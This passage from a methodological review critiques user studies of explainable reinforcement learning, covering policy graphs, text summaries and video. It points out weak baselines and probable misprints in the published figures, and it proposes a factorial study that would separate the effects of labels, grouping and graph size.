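The frames also affect the size of the benefit. Mountain Car has three actions, so guessing gives the right one a third of the time. Without a graph, only one of the 33 workers was right, and pure guessing would produce a result this low or lower about once in 37,000 tries. These workers had a definite but wrong idea of what the car would do. Most of them probably expected it to accelerate right, straight toward the goal. McCalmone and colleagues chose Mountain Car because the agent's actions can surprise a layperson, which makes it a good test of whether a graph can correct a false belief. For the same reason, the rise from 3% to 87% is weak evidence of how much a graph helps when a person's first guess is already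 correct.

The low baseline also makes the rival graphs look better than they are. People with the 2019 graph chose the right action 28% of the time, which is no better than guessing, yet both CAPS papers conclude that all three graphs helped people understand the agent. An unreadable graph may only have made them doubt their first idea and pick at random.

With only three frames, one unusually easy or hard frame could move a group's average by many points. Each frame received about 15 answers per group. A still frame also hides the car's speed, while the CAPS labels distinguish "slowly" from "quickly", so people may have chosen some wrong nodes because they couldn't see how fast the car was moving. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and plan to use short video clips.

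Finally, a worker could have answered both questions without following any arrows, using only a list of each node's label and most common action. Policy graphs are supposed to show what happens several steps later, and this study didn't test whether workers could read that from the graph.

Even so, people with no assumed knowledge of machine learning spent about two minutes on a labeled graph, and 70% of them both found the car's situation in it and read off the agent's next action. Almost everyone without a graph was wrong in the same situations. The unlabeled graphs were close to useless for this, which is a good reason to label a graph regardless of how the builder groups the states.

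### The effect of graph size

A larger graph makes the node question harder, because there are more nodes to search and their labels are more alike. But it can make the action question easier, because smaller groups of states tend to have one clear action. In a made-up example, readers of a six-node graph find the node 90% of the time and then read the right action 65% of the time, so they get both right 59% of the time. With 12 nodes, the figures might be 80% and 90%, which gives 72% for both, and with 30 nodes, 50% and 95%, which gives 48%.

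McCalmone and colleagues also tried CAPS graphs of several sizes. They report that the size chosen by the CAPS rule best balanced people's scores against how clearly each node points to one action. They found that people who identified the right node then chose the right action about 90% of the time. If that figure changes little with graph size, then size affects readers mainly by changing how hard it is to find the right node. Better labels, or a search box that finds the node from a description, might then let people use a larger graph.

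This is weak evidence for the CAPS rule as a general guide. The main comparison includes only the size the rule selected, and the paper doesn't state how many people saw each of the other sizes. The rule also uses no data about readers, and the size it selects depends on the penalty the builder sets for each node.

### Confidence after asking "what if"

Liu and colleagues ran a second study to test the step counts and failure probabilities they had added to the nodes. They sent an interactive tool to 50 students at Wake Forest University, although their tables list 51 people for Gridworld, a simple grid task, and 44 for Mountain Car. About three quarters of the participants said they knew nothing about reinforcement learning or had only heard of it.

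For each task, the students went through these stages:

1. They read a description of the task and rated their confidence from 0 to 3.
2. They saw the CAPS graph and answered three questions about it: how many steps the agent would need, how likely it was to fail from the start, and what it would do at a given node.
3. They asked up to three "what if" questions and judged whether the agent's behavior in each new scenario was optimal.
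4. They rated their confidence again.

| | Gridworld | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence rose | 15 of 51 (29.4%) | 21 of 44 (47.7%) |
| Confidence fell | 10 of 51 (19.6%) | 8 of 44 (18.2%) |
| No change | 26 of 51 (51.0%) | 15 of 44 (34.1%) |
| Started at the highest level | 31 | 16 |
| Rose, among those who started lower | 15 of 20 (75%) | 21 of 28 (75%) |

The abstract says that 68.2% of users became more confident, but neither table yields that number. It equals 30 of 44, and the most likely explanation is that the count includes students who started and ended at the highest level. In Mountain Car, adding nine such students to the 21 who rose gives exactly 30, and the published averages are compatible with that. The same method gives 72.5% in Gridworld, which would explain why the paper's introduction says "at least 68.2%". Those students had no room to rise, so it would be reasonable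 to leave them out of the calculation, but not to count them as having become more confident.

Liu and colleagues conclude from the larger rise in Mountain Car that their tool helps more in harder tasks. A simpler explanation is that more students started at the highest level in Gridworld and so could not rise. Among those who could, exactly the same share rose in both tasks, as the last row of the table shows.

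The study had no control group, so it can't establish what caused the rise. The students first saw the graph between the two ratings, so any effect of the "what if" questions is mixed with the effects of the graph itself and of spending longer on the task. The two ratings also seem to have asked about different things, with the first about understanding the environment and the last about understanding the agent's behavior. In Mountain Car, students ended with an average confidence between 2.4 and 2.7 regardless of where they had started. Some random variation in the ratings would produce part of this pattern, since low ratings can mostly go up and high ones can only go down.

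A rise in confidence isn't always good. A student who becomes less sure of a wrong idea has learned something. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ratings of confidence or understanding reflect users' opinions, not whether an explanation works in practice. They want researchers to measure what people can do with an explanation, such as find a fault in an agent or work alongside it, and to use ratings as a complement.

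The second CAPS study did include questions with right answers. Participants scored between 94% and 98% on the questions about failure probability and the action. But the graph contains both answers, so these scores show that people can find a number or an arrow on it. Scores were lower on the question about steps, at 60.8% in Gridworld and 79.5% in Mountain Car. Liu and colleagues suspect that in Gridworld people counted squares in the picture instead of using the graph.

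Students' confidence seems to have followed their understanding. In Mountain Car, 95.2% of the students whose confidence rose had answered the question about steps correctly, compared with 75.0% of those whose confidence fell. In Gridworld, the figures were 80.0% and 40.0%. The students answered this question before they asked any "what if" questions, so asking those can't have caused the difference. The groups whose confidence fell were small, with eight people in Mountain Car and ten in Gridworld.

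### Graphs against explanations of single decisions

Shefin and colleagues tested xSRL with people, using the obstacle-avoidance task Navigation 2. They compared three explanations: reward and risk estimates for single moments, a CAPS graph, and the xSRL graph, which combines the two. They tried each explanation with three agents that had different protections against attacks on their actions. The 270 participants, who were students or members of the survey site Prolific, were in nine groups of 30, one for each pairing of explanation and agent.

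Everyone first watched three videos, in which the agent succeeded normally, failed under attack, and succeeded under attack with protection. They then answered questions about what the agent would probably do in a risky state, why it would do so, and whether it would reach the goal safely. These are the average scores:

| Explanation | Unprotected agent | Protected agents |
|---|---|---|
| Single moments | 48.1% | 68.9% |
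| CAPS graph | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| xSRL graph | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Both graphs did better than the explanations of single moments. The gap was about 12 points for the unprotected agent, which would be hard to attribute to chance. For protected agents, CAPS led by only about five points, which could be chance with 90 people answering three questions each.

The scores don't support Shefin and colleagues' conclusion that xSRL beat CAPS, as they had predicted. The two graphs tied exactly for the unprotected agent and differed by ten answers out of 270 for protected agents. The study found no clear benefit from the extra figures on the nodes for people predicting the agent's behavior, though the figures may help a developer look for weak points.

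One published figure would change this picture if it were correct, but it is almost certainly a misprint. In the breakdown by agent, CAPS scores 40.2% for the protection method RRL-MF, while xSRL scores 78.9%. The three CAPS scores must average 73.7%, which requires 67.8% for that agent. Also, 30 people answering three questions give 90 answers, and no whole number of answers out of 90 works out to 40.2%.

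The participants also had to pick the safer of two agents, one protected and one not. Averaged over the three protection methods, 70% picked correctly with explanations of single moments, 84% with CAPS and 81% with xSRL. Their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. With CAPS, 90% picked correctly for RRL-MF and 83% for another method, AdvExRL, but 45% were highly confident for RRL-MF and 63% for AdvExRL.

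The comparison had no group without an explanation, so the scores include whatever people had learned from the videos. The question about reaching the goal also suits any graph, whatever its labels or grouping, because the graphs covered the whole route to the goal, while the single-moment explanations covered only a few of the riskiest states.

### Text and graphs against video

Two recent studies compare newer summaries with video, and in both of them people's preferences were much clearer than any effect on their answers.

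Admoni and colleagues compared SySLLM's written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS clips in a study of 192 people. Each person watched two minutes of an agent's behavior and then rated both kinds of summary. Participants rated the text higher on all eight measures of quality, including clarity and usefulness, and 75.5% preferred it overall. They then received one kind of summary and had to match it to the right agent among three short videos. They did better than chance with either kind, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two for any of the three agents. For one agent, people with the text were more confident but not significantly more accurate.

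Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did. This is useful but also risky, because any reason in the text is the language model's inference, which can be poor even when it is clearly written.

Bauer and colleagues used a more practical test for Behavior Graphs. Their 18 participants looked at 60 recorded runs of a robot in each of three tasks and decided which new demonstrations would improve the robot most. The researchers had already collected 30 demonstrations for every option, retrained the robot on each set and measured its success rate. So they could score each decision by how far the chosen option fell short of the best one.

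Each of the 18 participants used the graph for one task and a video browser for another, then chose between them for a third. Sixteen chose the graph. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated time pressure 26.1 points (40.3%) lower with the graph and effort 22.9 points (37.6%) lower. Their confidence and the quality of their decisions were about the same with both.

The decision scores don't rule out a real difference in either direction. On average, the choices made with the graph lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points more, with a 95% range from 6.1 points better to 8.5 points worse. In the cooking task, none of the options made a significant difference to the robot, so an excellent analysis couldn't have scored much better than a poor one. The time result is a rating of how rushed people felt, not a measurement of how long they took.

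A user of a Behavior Graph can click on a node and watch the runs that passed through it, so the study compared video organized by a graph with video sorted only by success or failure. Linking nodes to clips may also be the best way to use a policy graph, since the graph gives the reader an overview and the clips show what a label such as "moving left slowly" looks like. Bauer and colleagues let the user choose the number of nodes and didn't test how that number affects decisions.

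Graphs can also be the wrong format for some questions, such as how a team coordinates. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, readers did worse on such questions with a separate graph for each agent, even though each graph highlighted that agent's most likely sequence of tasks.

### A study that would separate labels, grouping and size

The first CAPS study compared graphs that differed in several ways at once. To separate the causes, a researcher can vary each one independently. Some made-up scores for getting both questions right show why this matters:

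| | No labels | Labels in words |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping by feature importance | 20% | 65% |
| Grouping with CLTree | 25% | 70% |

Here the labels add 45 points and the change of grouping adds five. A study that tested only the top left and bottom right cells would find a difference of 50 points but couldn't show how much each change contributed. It would find the same difference if the bottom left score were 60% and the top right 30%, though the grouping would then account for most of it.

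A full design would test both grouping methods with and without labels at three sizes, such as 8, 16 and 32 nodes, which makes 12 kinds of graph. Both methods should use the same agent, recorded steps, predicates and labeling procedure. The researcher would adjust ε and the height of the CLTree until the graph sizes match as closely as possible.

With 60 people per graph, the study needs 720 people, each of whom contributes to all three comparisons. Labels would be shown to 360 people and withheld from the other 360, and the two ways of grouping would split people equally too. Groups of that size are enough to detect a difference between 60% and 70% about four times in five, even if each person answers only once. Each size would have 240 people, enough to detect a difference of about 12 points equally often.

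Adding two more groups would answer questions that the earlier studies left open. One group would get no graph, and the other would get a list of the labeled nodes with their most common actions but no arrows. If people do as well with the list as with the graph, the arrows aren't helping them.

Some of the questions should then require participants to use the graph's arrows. In Mountain Car, a single step changes little, so the researcher could ask which situation the car will reach after it leaves the current one, or whether it will climb the left slope again before it reaches the goal. Participants should not learn the correct node until they have answered every question about that situation.

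The study needs a few dozen short clips drawn at random from the agent's runs, rather than three frames picked by hand. It also needs a separate set of clips from critical states. Answers from the group without a graph would show which clips mislead people, so the researcher could report the graph's benefit separately for misleading and ordinary clips. The analysis should include every answer and allow for differences between clips as well as between people.

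Each answer also needs separate scores for whether it matches the graph and whether it matches the agent. If people read the graph correctly but wrongly predict what the agent will do, the builder has to make the graph more accurate. If they misread an accurate graph, the builder has to change the labels, the layout or the number of nodes.
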